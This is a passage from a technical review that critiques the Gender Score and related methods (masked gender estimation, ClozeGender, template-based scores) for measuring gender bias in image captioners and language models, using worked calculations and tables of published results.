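GPT-2 also doesn't take the photograph as input. In the original theory, the starting probability is the chance that a statement is true, but GPT-2's probability measures how predictable the words are. A common phrase therefore gets a high value whether or not it fits the image.

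The second input, sim, is the cosine similarity between the SBERT embeddings of the caption and the object word. This is a general-purpose measure that doesn't single out gender, although Blok and colleagues wanted the similarity to fit the question. Sabir and Padró also warn that other words in the caption can distort the result. For example, "hitting" has its own male association, which can affect a tennis caption whatever the object is.

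The third input, P(object), is the classifier's confidence in the object label. The filter described earlier has already removed labels below 0.2.

For the umbrella caption, Sabir and Padró report a similarity of 0.20 with both "man" and "woman", and Gender Scores of 0.12 for "man" and 0.13 for "woman". Unless rounding hides a difference between the similarities, the slightly higher score for "woman" comes from GPT-2's text probabilities rather than from the umbrella label. The two scores are only meaningful relative to each other. They add up to 0.25 rather than 1, so the 0.12 is not a 12% chance that the person is a man.

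### Low, high and negative similarity

This table shows how the score depends on similarity if GPT-2 gives the caption a probability of 0.175 and the classifier's confidence is 0.5:

| Similarity | α | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.36 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Blok and colleagues defined similarity only from 0 to 1, but a cosine can be negative. A negative cosine makes α greater than 1 and lowers the score, as in the first row. This drop would break the assumption that visual context only raises a probability. Sabir and Padró avoid this by using GPT-2's probability alone when the cosine is zero or below, so the score in the first row would be 0.175 instead of 0.09.

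This rule discards some information. If an object has a cosine of −0.3 with the "man" caption and 0 with the "woman" caption, it fits "woman" better, but both scores stay at GPT-2's starting values. When both cosines are positive, an object can still count against a gender by raising that gender's score less than the other's.

### Confident detections count least

In the original theory, the exponent 1 − P(tigers) measures how surprising the news is. Sabir and Padró replace P(tigers) with the classifier's confidence that the object is in the image. But P(tigers) describes what someone believed before the news, whereas the classifier computes its confidence after processing the photograph. That confidence measures how good the evidence is, so the formula treats good evidence as unsurprising.

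With a GPT-2 probability of 0.175 and a similarity of 0.3, the score depends on the confidence as follows:

| Classifier's confidence | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | 0.175 |

A label that barely passes the filter doubles the score, while an almost certain one hardly changes it. For the clearest objects, the Gender Score therefore mostly reflects the relative probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the two captions. An audit of objects and gender should instead give more weight to the more certain labels, because doubtful ones are more likely to be false.

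Sabir and Padró argue that very frequent objects are weak evidence of gender because they can appear with anyone. That would be a good reason to use an object's frequency, but frequency is different from confidence that the object is in a particular image. Lipstick may be rare in a set of photographs and still unmistakable in one of them. The single-label version of the 2022 re-ranker was closer to the theory, because Sabir and colleagues estimated P(object) from how often the word occurs in film and television subtitles. With three labels, they used the average probability of the three.

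### Averages for seven captioners

Sabir and Padró computed the gender-object distance and the Gender Score for captions that seven captioning models generated for the 5,000 test images. One of the models, Transformer, is named after its type of neural network. TraCLIPS-Reward learned by trial and error, with a reward for captions that match the image according to CLIP and match human captions according to CIDEr. BLIP-2 contains a language model with 2.7 billion parameters.

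| Captioner | Distance, man | Distance, woman | Ratio toward men | Score, man | Score, woman | Ratio toward men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.062 | 0.033 | 0.65 | 0.194 | 0.187 | 0.50 |
| AoANet | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.56 | 0.210 | 0.201 | 0.51 |
| ViLBERT | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.55 | 0.217 | 0.207 | 0.51 |
| OSCAR | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.58 | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.50 |
| BLIP | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.55 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.50 |
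| TraCLIPS-Reward | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.56 | 0.194 | 0.185 | 0.51 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.53 | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

The distance ratios run from 0.53 for BLIP-2 to 0.65 for Transformer, while the Gender Score ratios are all 0.50 or 0.51. The difference between 0.50 and 0.51 is partly due to truncation, because the published averages give ratios between 0.506 and 0.512 when calculated to three decimals. OSCAR's distance ratio of 0.58 looks like a misprint, since its two averages give 0.55.

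Sabir and Padró conclude that their score "balances the bias better than direct Cosine Distance", mainly because not all objects have a strong gender bias. This would mean that cosine distance overstates the bias and the score corrects it. However, the formula would pull the ratio toward 0.5 even if the objects were strongly biased.

The following check is not in the paper. It uses Transformer's average similarities, 0.062 and 0.033, and assumes that GPT-2 gives both captions a probability of 0.175 and that the classifier's confidence is 0.5:

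α for "man" = (0.938 / 1.062)^0.5 = 0.940, so the score is 0.175^0.940 = 0.194

α for "woman" = (0.967 / 1.033)^0.5 = 0.968, so the score is 0.175^0.968 = 0.185

ratio toward men = 0.194 / (0.194 + 0.185) = 0.51

The ratio falls from 0.65 to 0.51 even though the objects, captions and similarities are the same. The results are close to the published scores of 0.194 and 0.187. For the neutral word "person", which has a similarity of 0.075, the same assumptions give 0.199, and the published score is 0.201. The match can only be approximate because applying the formula to average inputs is not the same as averaging its results. The two assumed values were also chosen to fit the published scores.

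If the similarity with "woman" were 0, the distance ratio would be 1.00, the most male-leaning value possible without negative cosines, but the Gender Score ratio would be only 0.53.

### Why the ratio moves toward 0.5

The cause is easiest to see in the log-odds, the natural logarithm of one gender's value divided by the other's. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a ratio of 0.5. For the gender-object distance, they are

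log-odds = ln(sim with man / sim with woman)

which is ln(0.062 / 0.033) = 0.63 for Transformer. For the Gender Score, if GPT-2 gives both captions the same probability P,

log-odds = (α for woman − α for man) × ln(1/P)

When similarities are small, α is roughly 1 − 2 × (1 − P(object)) × sim. Substituting this gives

log-odds ≈ 2 × (1 − P(object)) × ln(1/P) × (sim with man − sim with woman)

For Transformer, this is 2 × 0.5 × 1.743 × 0.029 = 0.05, or a ratio of 0.51. The distance ratio depends on how many times larger one similarity is than the other, whereas the score depends on the difference between them. If both similarities were ten times larger, at 0.62 and 0.33, the distance ratio would still be 0.65, but the score ratio would rise to 0.60.

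The score is therefore near 0.5 whenever the similarities are close together, as small similarities always are. The difference between similarities is arguably better to use than their ratio, since ratios of numbers near zero are unstable, as the previous section explained. But a ratio of 0.51 on this scale can't be compared directly with 0.65 on the other, and the drop from one to the other doesn't show how many objects are biased.

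The formula also weakens any gender lean in GPT-2's own probabilities. Suppose GPT-2 gives "man" 0.20 and "woman" 0.15, a ratio of 0.57, and the object has a similarity of 0.40 with both captions. With a confidence of 0.5, α is 0.65 for both, which multiplies the log-odds by 0.65 and lowers the ratio to 0.55. So even an object with no gender lean makes the result look more balanced, and the effect grows with the object's similarity to the captions.

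The same table includes a comparison that the formula doesn't affect, which Sabir and Padró call leakage. For most captioners, it matches the captioner's count of gendered captions divided by the human count. Human captions gave 930 cases for men and 291 for women. Transformer's leakage is 0.85 for men and 1.40 for women, so it paired men with objects 15% less often than human annotators did, and women 40% more often. ViLBERT came closest to the human count for women, at 1.06. The captioners differ much more clearly in leakage than in their average Gender Scores.

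### Ratios for single objects

For four objects, Sabir and Padró compare the ratio toward men from counting with the ratio from the Gender Score. Each cell gives the counting result first:

| Captioner | Skateboard | Kitchen | Motorcycle | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.61 |
| AoANet | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
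| ViLBERT | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| OSCAR | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.83 |
| BLIP | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| TraCLIPS-Reward | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.89 |

Sabir and Padró take the close agreement as support for their score. The agreement is surprising because the formula pulls averages strongly toward 0.5. If GPT-2 gives both captions the same probability P, the ratio is highest when the object has a similarity of 1 with "man" and 0 with "woman". The scores are then 1 and P, and the ratio is 1 / (1 + P). With P at 0.175, the ratio is 0.85, well below the 0.96 for skateboards.

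The paper's own scores for individual objects point the same way. Sabir and Padró list scores for 45 randomly selected objects in Transformer's captions:

| Object | Score, man | Score, woman | Ratio toward men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking stick | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Ballplayer | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Ski | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dishwasher | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Umbrella | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
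| Restaurant | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Overskirt | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Reflex camera | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published scores. No object on the full list has a ratio above 0.59. Twenty-four objects lean toward women, 16 lean toward men, and five have equal scores.

The ratios for skateboards and the other three objects probably depend on how many captions mention each gender, but this is an inference because Sabir and Padró don't explain how they combined the scores for each object. They may have added up the scores instead of averaging them. If a captioner wrote 96 skateboard captions with "man" and 4 with "woman", and each scored 0.2, the totals would be 19.2 and 0.8. The ratio of the "man" total to the combined total would be 0.96, the same as from counting captions, because the score cancels out. They may instead have counted how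 often each gender had the higher score.

Under either explanation, agreement with the counting method only weakly supports the Gender Score. If the scores are summed for each gender, the two methods would agree whenever captions about men and women had similar average scores, regardless of what the scores measured.

The cases where counting and the Gender Score disagree show more about what the score adds. For OSCAR's kitchen captions, counting gives 0.58 for men and 0.41 for women, while the Gender Score gives 0.42 and 0.57. If the ratios come from totals, the captions about women must have had an average score about 1.9 times that of the captions about men. The published figures could also contain a mistake, because the second pair is nearly the first in reverse order. For Transformer's baseball captions, the ratio falls by a similar amount, from 0.75 to 0.61, but without this reversal.

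### ClozeGender, a version for text

Sabir and Padró also tried their score on Twitter profiles, with a keyword from each text in place of an image object. Counting gave a ratio toward men of 0.55, and the Gender Score gave 0.50. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, developed this text-only approach into a new measure called ClozeGender. A cloze task asks the reader to fill in a missing word, here a pronoun at the end of a sentence:

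ClozeGender score = P(pronoun, given the preceding words)^(1 − sim)

The similarity is the cosine between the word embeddings of the pronoun and one chosen word in the sentence, such as a noun, a verb or an occupation. The formula doesn't use classifier confidence, so the most confident detections no longer count least. At small similarities, the exponent is almost the same as the old one with a confidence of 0.5. For a similarity of 0.062, the new exponent is 0.938 and the old one is 0.940. A negative cosine raises the exponent above 1 and lowers the score, without a special rule.

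ClozeGender also starts from the probability of the pronoun itself instead of a mean over the sentence, which hides most of the gender difference. This gives the similarities more influence, because the log-odds still contain the factor ln(1/P), which is large when P is small, as it often is for a single word. For example, if the similarity is 0.30 with "him" and 0.25 with "her", the ratio toward men is 0.52 when both pronouns have a probability of 0.175, and 0.56 when both have a probability of 0.01.

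To test the measure, Sabir and Sharma built a dataset called GenderLexicon. It has 837 unique sentences, each in three versions ending in "him", "her" and "them", for a total of 2,511. A typical one is "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by [him/her]". ChatGPT wrote the sentences from an example, and three people corrected them and marked the occupation, noun and verb in each. A second version of the dataset replaces the occupation with "someone".

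For the chef sentence, GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, gave a ratio toward "him" of 0.47. Adjusting for the noun "recipe" lowered this to 0.38, and adjusting for the verb "crafted" lowered it to 0.44. With "someone" instead of "the chef", the ratio was 0.35 before any adjustment, so the occupation had apparently made "him" more likely.

Over the whole dataset, the results with five different word embeddings were:

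| Adjustment | With occupation | With "someone" |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 XL only) | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Noun | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Verb | 0.46 to 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Sabir and Sharma conclude that nouns lean toward female pronouns and verbs toward male ones. The finding for nouns holds with all five embeddings, but the finding for verbs is weaker. Verbs score above 0.5 with only three of the embeddings, and with none when "someone" replaces the occupation.

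Verbs had a much stronger male lean in WinoBias and WinoGender, two older sets of sentences about occupations. The ratio was between 0.81 and 0.98 after adjusting for the verb, compared with 0.39 to 0.70 after adjusting for the occupation. The pronoun can appear anywhere in these sentences, so Sabir and Sharma went back to averaging probabilities over the whole sentence. They also define the dataset ratio by counting how often a context goes with each pronoun, so a high ratio can come from many tiny preferences in the same direction and doesn't show that any single verb has a strong association.

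The choice of neutral word also affects the result. With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the ratio toward men was 0.41 for sentences with "someone" and 0.65 for the same sentences with "person". An auditor who wanted a neutral baseline could therefore find a lean toward women or men, depending on the word.

Sabir and Sharma also checked how well the scores reflect human annotators' choices of pronoun. GPT-2 XL alone reached 0.71 on their measure, and the adjusted scores reached 0.72 or 0.73, so the similarity term adds little. The annotators were not a neutral standard, since without instructions they chose male pronouns about 81% of the time across all occupations. When they could look up unfamiliar occupations, for instance in labour statistics, the male share fell by 20% for two of the three annotators.

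Sabir and Sharma applied the measure to larger models and reported that bias grows with size in Meta's Llama 3.1. Before any adjustment, the 8-billion-parameter version had a ratio of 0.48 and the 70-billion one 0.51, both too close to parity to support a claim about size. The clearest difference was between the 8-billion-parameter model and a version of it trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. That version had a ratio of 0.63, which stayed above 0.5 after adjusting for nouns, verbs or occupations with either of two embeddings.

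## Predicting the masked gender word

Masked gender estimation uses the Gender Score to guess the gender word hidden from a caption. Sabir and Padró count these guesses over the test split and use the counts as their main evidence that the score measures bias more accurately than counting objects and genders does.

### Two versions of one caption

For the umbrella photograph, the procedure runs as follows:

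1. A captioner writes "a woman holding an umbrella in the rain".
2. The program hides "woman" and makes two versions of the sentence, one with "man" and one with "woman".
3. It computes a Gender Score for each version from GPT-2's probability for the sentence and the image label "umbrella". The scores are 0.12 for "man" and 0.13 for "woman".
4. It records "woman", the word with the higher score.

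The program repeats this for the other test captions, then divides the number of "man" results by the total to get a ratio toward men.

GPT-2 and SBERT process only complete sentences, so neither fills in the masked word. BERT does fill it in, in one of the two baselines that Sabir and Padró use for comparison. It takes the sentence with [MASK] in it, without image labels, and returns the most likely word from its whole vocabulary. For "a [MASK] feeding a giraffe through a fence", that word was "dog". For other captions it returned "waiter" and "mother", which Sabir and Padró treat as "man" and "woman". The second baseline uses only GPT-2's probabilities.

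Recording only the winner means it no longer matters that the formula pulls the two scores together, as described in the previous section, because 0.13 beats 0.12 just as 0.90 would. But it also discards the size of the lead. If "man" led by 0.01 in every caption, the ratio toward men would be 1.00. Small leads seem to be common. The paper gives both scores for 18 masked captions, and in 16 of them the scores differ by 0.03 or less.

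An image label can change the winner only if it is more similar to one version of the caption than to the other. When both similarities are positive and equal, the formula raises both probabilities to the same power, and the larger one stays larger. In this table, GPT-2 gives the "man" version a made-up probability of 0.20 and the "woman" version 0.19:

| Similarity, man | Similarity, woman | Classifier's confidence | Score, man | Score, woman | Winner |
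|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.258 | man |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.251 | 0.258 | woman |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.210 | 0.203 | man |

In the second row, the label reverses GPT-2's preference. In the third row, the similarities are the same but the classifier is more certain of the object, and the guess again follows GPT-2's preference. Labels are therefore most likely to change a guess when the classifier is less certain of them.

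### Ratios with and without image labels

The next table gives the ratio toward men for each captioner, calculated from the published counts. "Counting" is the co-occurrence ratio for the captions as written.

| Captioner | Counting | GPT-2 alone | BERT alone | Masked estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.660 | 0.802 | 0.737 | 0.739 |
| AoANet | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.755 | 0.712 |
| ViLBERT | 0.693 | 0.753 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
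| OSCAR | 0.674 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.727 |
| BLIP | 0.668 | 0.712 | 0.735 | 0.698 |
| TraCLIPS-Reward | 0.669 | 0.747 | 0.756 | 0.681 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.748 | 0.676 |

Masked estimation gives a higher ratio than counting for all seven captioners. Sabir and Padró attribute this to their model's ability to detect strong links between objects and gender. But GPT-2 alone, which gets no image labels, also gives a higher ratio than counting for all seven, so the extra male lean is present before the labels are added. The Gender Score starts from GPT-2's probabilities, so comparing the second and fourth columns of numbers comes closest to showing the effect of the labels. With them, the ratio falls by 0.01 to 0.08 for six captioners and rises slightly for ViLBERT.

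Text-only BERT gives similar results. For Transformer and ViLBERT, its ratio is almost the same as that of masked estimation. For the other five captioners, masked estimation leans less toward men than BERT does. A model can therefore produce much of the skew from the caption's words alone.

Captions also name objects. "Umbrella" appears in both the umbrella caption and the image labels, so BERT and GPT-2 can use it too. The comparison therefore isolates what the labels add to the caption, which is less than what objects contribute overall. The labels' contribution could be measured by shuffling them, so that each caption is scored with objects from a different photograph. If the ratio stayed the same, the match between label and image would not be affecting it.

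Part of the skew may also be unrelated to the photograph. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, so when a caption starts with "a man" or "a woman", the probability of the gender word depends only on "a". If "man" is the more likely continuation, every such caption is skewed toward men by the same amount, whether it describes a kitchen or a skateboard. BERT uses the words on both sides of the mask but could still have a general bias toward "man". Testing both models on captions with little content, such as "a [MASK] standing in a room", would show how large this bias is.

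The paper gives no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for Transformer is about 0.03 either way for both masked estimation and BERT, while their ratios differ by 0.002. If the two sets of guesses were independent, only the differences for TraCLIPS-Reward and BLIP-2 would be clearly larger than chance would explain. But both sets come from captions of the same photographs, so they are not independent, and comparing them caption by caption could detect smaller differences.

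### The human counts and the "leakage" column

The 930 cases for men and 291 for women in the human captions give a ratio of 0.76. Sabir and Padró describe the human reference as an average over the five captions of each image. They describe the leakage column as comparing human captions with output that uses gender-related objects to influence the gender prediction. For all seven captioners, however, it is close to the captioner's count divided by the human count:

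| Captioner | Men, count / 930 | Men, published | Women, count / 291 | Women, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.852 | 0.85 | 1.402 | 1.40 |
| AoANet | 0.828 | 0.82 | 1.265 | 1.29 |
| ViLBERT | 0.755 | 0.75 | 1.069 | 1.06 |
| OSCAR | 0.909 | 0.93 | 1.405 | 1.40 |
| BLIP | 0.833 | 0.83 | 1.323 | 1.32 |
| TraCLIPS-Reward | 0.827 | 0.82 | 1.309 | 1.30 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.747 | 0.73 | 1.223 | 1.22 |

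Eleven of the 14 published values match the division once truncated to two decimals, and the other three are off by less than 0.03. A number like this can't reveal whether an object influenced a gender word. A captioner that wrote "woman" more often for any reason at all, such as a general reluctance to write "person", would have a high value for women. (Other researchers use "leakage" for how well a trained classifier can recover gender from a model's output.)

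The human counts cast doubt on the paper's claim to measure "amplified" bias. The human captions have a ratio of 0.76, while the seven captioners' ratios are between 0.66 and 0.69, so all seven lean less toward men than people do, the opposite of amplification. Their captions mention women 7% to 41% more often than the human captions do, and men less often. The captioners could still amplify bias for single objects. For example, a captioner that wrote "woman" too often for images with umbrellas would amplify the link between umbrellas and women while bringing the overall ratio closer to parity.

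Masked estimation gives ratios of 0.68 to 0.77 after rounding, which are closer to the human ratio of 0.76 than the counting ratios are. This isn't a reason to prefer it to the text-only baselines, which are closer still. The average difference from the human ratio is 0.090 for counting, 0.049 for masked estimation, 0.031 for GPT-2 alone and 0.015 for BERT alone.

### What the accuracy claim would need

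A matching ratio is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose 76 photographs show men and 24 show women, and a program guesses "man" for 76 of them, chosen at random. Its ratio matches the photographs exactly, but on average it would label only 63 or 64 of them correctly. A program that always guessed "man" would label 76 correctly, even though its ratio would be 1.00 instead of 0.76.

Sabir and Padró say that their score is more accurate than counting when there is leakage, or when a person's gender isn't obvious and the captioner gets it wrong. These claims are about individual photographs, so testing them would require knowing the gender that people assign to the person in each photograph, finding the captions that got it wrong, and checking whether the masked guess predicts those errors. The paper reports only totals and gives no accuracy for any method, including BERT, which it describes as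 struggling to predict the correct gender.

It is also unclear what a correct guess would mean. If the score predicted the true gender very well, that would show that captions and objects carry information about gender, which would be useful for identifying people. But a good measure of a captioner's bias should also match the captioner's mistakes.

*Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, by Qiu, Dou and colleagues, studies metrics that use a model to rate captions. Such a metric may give a higher score to "a woman is calculating an account book" than to the same caption with "a man", even if every accountant in the image is male. The two captions differ in one word, as in masked estimation, but the image makes one of them wrong, so the higher score is an error and not only an association.

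### The captions that go missing

Every pair of scores has a winner unless the scores are equal, so masked estimation should produce about as many results as there are gendered captions. It produces far fewer:

| Captioner | Counting | GPT-2 alone | BERT alone | Masked estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,200 | 815 | 711 | 833 |
| AoANet | 1,138 | 861 | 703 | 740 |
| ViLBERT | 1,013 | 598 | 675 | 687 |
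| OSCAR | 1,254 | 860 | 781 | 867 |
| BLIP | 1,160 | 765 | 736 | 794 |
| TraCLIPS-Reward | 1,150 | 811 | 739 | 788 |
| BLIP-2 | 1,051 | 740 | 717 | 737 |

Some of the loss for BERT makes sense because an answer like "dog" has no gender. Sabir and Padró don't explain the loss for the other two methods. Counting may include a caption once for each object in it, while masked estimation includes it once. Sabir and Padró may also have dropped captions whose scores were equal after rounding, which would help explain why the totals differ between methods.

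The gap could produce the whole result. Counting finds 792 cases for men and 408 for women in Transformer's captions, while masked estimation finds 616 and 217, which is 176 fewer for men and 191 fewer for women. If these missing cases were the captions left out, the masked guess could have agreed with the captioner on every remaining caption, and the ratio would still have risen from 0.66 to 0.74. The same is true of the other six captioners, because masked estimation finds fewer men and fewer women than counting for each of them. Including the 367 missing cases could have put Transformer's ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 0.82, depending on how many were assigned to each gender.

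Both methods leave out captions without a gender word, which may exclude more captions about men than about women. Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023), in *Run Like a Girl! Sports-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*, found that people describing someone playing a sport use names like "tennis player" or "surfer" more often for men and boys (46%) than for women and girls (35%). Suppose a dataset has 100 male and 100 female athletes, and annotators use a gender word for everyone who doesn't get a sports name. That leaves 54 captions about men and 65 about women, a ratio of 0.45 even though the dataset is balanced. The ratio of 0.76 in the human captions may therefore understate how many men are in the photographs. A captioner that learns the same habit will also undercount men. Sabir and Padró note that TraCLIPS-Reward often writes "baseball player" or "person", which may be why its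 baseball ratio of 0.50 is so far from the other captioners'.

### Laptops, tennis and a wine bottle

Sabir and Padró publish the scores for a number of masked captions together with BERT's guess. These are some of them:

| Caption after the mask | Image label | Similarity, man / woman | Score, man / woman | BERT's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sitting on a couch with two laptops | laptop | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.25 | woman |
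| sitting on a bench holding a tennis racket | tennis ball | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.50 | man |
| sitting at a table preparing food | wine bottle | 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.06 | woman |
| riding skis down a snow-covered slope | walking stick | 0 / 0 | 0.11 / 0.09 | man |
| holding an umbrella in the rain | umbrella | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.13 | man |
| holding a sandwich and french fries | spaghetti squash | 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.39 | waiter |
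| playing a video game in a living room | remote control | 0.24 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.31 | man |

The paper counts the laptop caption as a failure for BERT and a success for the Gender Score. Sabir and Padró attribute BERT's guess of "woman" to the word "couch", and say their score balances the bias because it is equal for "man" and "woman". Nothing in the caption favours either gender, so a tie is sensible. But a method that has to choose one gender can't use a tie, and the two scores would probably differ at the third decimal place. The explanation about "couch" is also only a guess, which could be tested by replacing the word with "chair" and running BERT again.

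Sabir and Padró admit that the tennis caption is a failure. The score leans toward "woman", which they attribute to "sitting" and "holding", verbs they consider to have a female association. For another tennis caption in the paper, "a [MASK] hitting a tennis ball on a tennis court", both scores are 0.45. The two captions have the same image label, so something else must account for the difference. Both versions of each caption contain the same verbs, so the verbs can affect which word scores higher only through the way GPT-2 and SBERT combine them with "man" or "woman". SBERT seems to be involved, since the lead in similarity for "woman" grows from 0.02 in the "hitting" caption to 0.06 in the "sitting" one.

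In the wine bottle example, neither version of the caption has a positive similarity with the label, so the program falls back on GPT-2. It records "woman" on a lead of 0.01, although the wine bottle had no effect on the result. The same happens with the skiing caption, except that GPT-2 scores "man" higher. Both results count as much in the totals as those the object did influence. The paper doesn't report how often the fallback happens. If it is common, many of the results that masked estimation counts come from GPT-2 alone.

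The sandwich caption has the biggest lead of any published example, at 0.15. Its label, "spaghetti squash", looks like a classifier error. Other labels also don't fit their captions, such as "zebra" for the giraffe and "hair spray" for a caption about someone holding a baby. The sandwich caption's scores may be an error too, because the same pair, 0.24 and 0.39, appears as the similarities for the baby caption.

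The paper gives BERT's prediction for 16 captions. Leaving aside one tie and two captions where BERT predicted "dog", BERT and masked estimation disagree on five of them. In all five, BERT predicts a male word and the Gender Score favours "woman". This is consistent with masked estimation's lower ratios for five of the captioners, but 16 captions are too few to generalise from, and authors choose examples to make a point.

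### Twitter profiles

The Twitter study uses short self-descriptions from a public dataset with human judgements of each user's gender. A BERT-based keyword extractor picks a word, such as "family" or "travel", to use in place of the image label. Sabir and Padró conclude that some keywords are strongly biased, with "novel", "beauty" and "hometown" linked to women and "gaming", "coffee" and "inspiration" to men.

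The scores support this only for some words. A profile about writing novels full of family drama and romance scored 0.22 for "man" and 0.34 for "woman", and one about leaving a hometown scored 0.14 and 0.21. The beauty blogger, who also mentions metal music, scored 0.15 and 0.17. A profile about gaming scored 0.14 and 0.13, so any bias is slight. One of the widest gaps, 0.04 against 0.19, is for "be without fear", which contains no obviously gendered word, and a web and iOS developer's profile scored slightly higher for "woman". The paper doesn't explain where "man" or "woman" goes in a text like "Let's grab coffee", so it is hard to tell what these scores compare.

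The user-profile dataset was the paper's best opportunity to test accuracy, because it includes a gender label for each user and a measure of the annotators' confidence. Sabir and Padró highlight profiles where their score disagrees with the human judgement, but they report only the overall ratios for the dataset, 0.55 from the labels and 0.50 from the score, and no accuracy figure. The score moves the ratio toward parity here, whereas masked estimation moved it away on captions, but neither shift can count as an improvement without accuracy figures.

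### The stated limitations and the case for pre-trained models

Sabir and Padró acknowledge that their score depends heavily on the similarity between gender and object, and that a very high or very low similarity can distort the result. They add that the pre-trained models have their own biases. They say the problem is worst when a caption contains several words besides the object that are strongly linked to one gender, as in the tennis example.

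They also warn that racial bias can emerge when a method removes gender bias. Their evidence is that GN-GloVe places "black" closer to "person" and "woman" than other colours, such as "white". This evidence is doubtful because the words may well be fragments of animal names. "Black" and "white" appear in their lists of frequent image objects, and ResNet-152's categories include "black swan" and "white wolf". A better example is a caption from a model trained with CLIP rewards, which mentioned race as well as gender by describing someone as an "asian woman".

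Sabir and Padró also argue that pre-trained models, though biased themselves, are suitable for measuring bias because they represent the real world better than COCO, whose captions come from a closed set of images and annotators. Their score works on any captions or other text, whereas an earlier method needed expensive human labels for the people in COCO photographs.

This defence is fair if the aim is to learn how people write about men, women and objects in general, but it is less convincing for an audit of a particular captioner. Given the same caption and image labels, GPT-2 and SBERT produce the same scores whichever captioner wrote the sentence, and replacing GPT-2 with another language model could change the ratio without any change in the captions. Avoiding human labels makes the method easy to apply to new data, but without them it can't distinguish a stereotyped guess from a correct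 one.

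## Masked-word tests in models that see the image

The Gender Score takes its probabilities from GPT-2, which never receives the photograph and isn't the captioner under audit. Auditors can test some vision-language models more directly. VL-BERT, a relative of BERT, takes a photograph and a sentence together and was trained in part to predict hidden words from both. An auditor can give it the umbrella photograph, hide a word in the caption and read the probabilities it assigns to the missing word, so any preference in those probabilities comes from the audited model.

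Most tests of this kind also hide a different word from masked gender estimation, which hides "woman" and leaves "umbrella" in the caption. A typical test of a vision-language model hides "umbrella" and compares how probable that word is when the caption contains "man" and when it contains "woman".

### Correcting for a general preference

The scoring comes from research on text alone. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, tested BERT with templates, which are simple sentences with slots for a gender word and for an attribute such as an occupation. They gave BERT "[MASK] is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he". Then they hid the occupation too, giving "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and recorded the probability of "he" again. The association is

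association of "he" with "programmer" = log [P("he" in "[MASK] is a programmer") / P("he" in "[MASK] is a [MASK]")]

Their bias score is this value for "he" minus the value for "she".

The probability on the bottom is a baseline. BERT may prefer "he" in any sentence of this shape, and without the baseline that general preference would look like a fact about programmers. The same problem arises with captions, as these made-up probabilities show:

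| Sentence | "man" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| a [MASK] holding an umbrella in the rain | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| a [MASK] holding an [MASK] in the rain | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Natural log of the ratio | −0.22 | 0.18 |

Adding "umbrella" to the caption lowered the probability of "man" and raised that of "woman". The score for "man" minus the score for "woman" is about −0.4, which indicates an association between umbrellas and women. A test that recorded only the top word would count the umbrella caption as male, because "man" is more likely than "woman" both with and without "umbrella". Sabir and Padró's text-only BERT comparison does not correct for how likely each word is without the object.

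Kurita and colleagues compared their score with WEAT, the association test based on cosines, on five of WEAT's categories. WEAT found no significant associations in BERT's embeddings at the 1% level, while the new score found one in every category. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of words. For the new score, they replaced the original word lists with common words such as "he", "girls" and "men", because many of the original words made the templates ungrammatical.

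The baseline can also introduce a bias of its own. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, applied the same score to RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, and varied the wording of one template. This table gives the share of personality traits that leaned male, with Kurita and colleagues' BERT results in the top row:

| Model and wording | Positive traits | Negative traits |
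|---|---|---|
| BERT, "he is …" | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| RoBERTa, "he is …" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| RoBERTa, "he was …" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| RoBERTa, "he can be described as …" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

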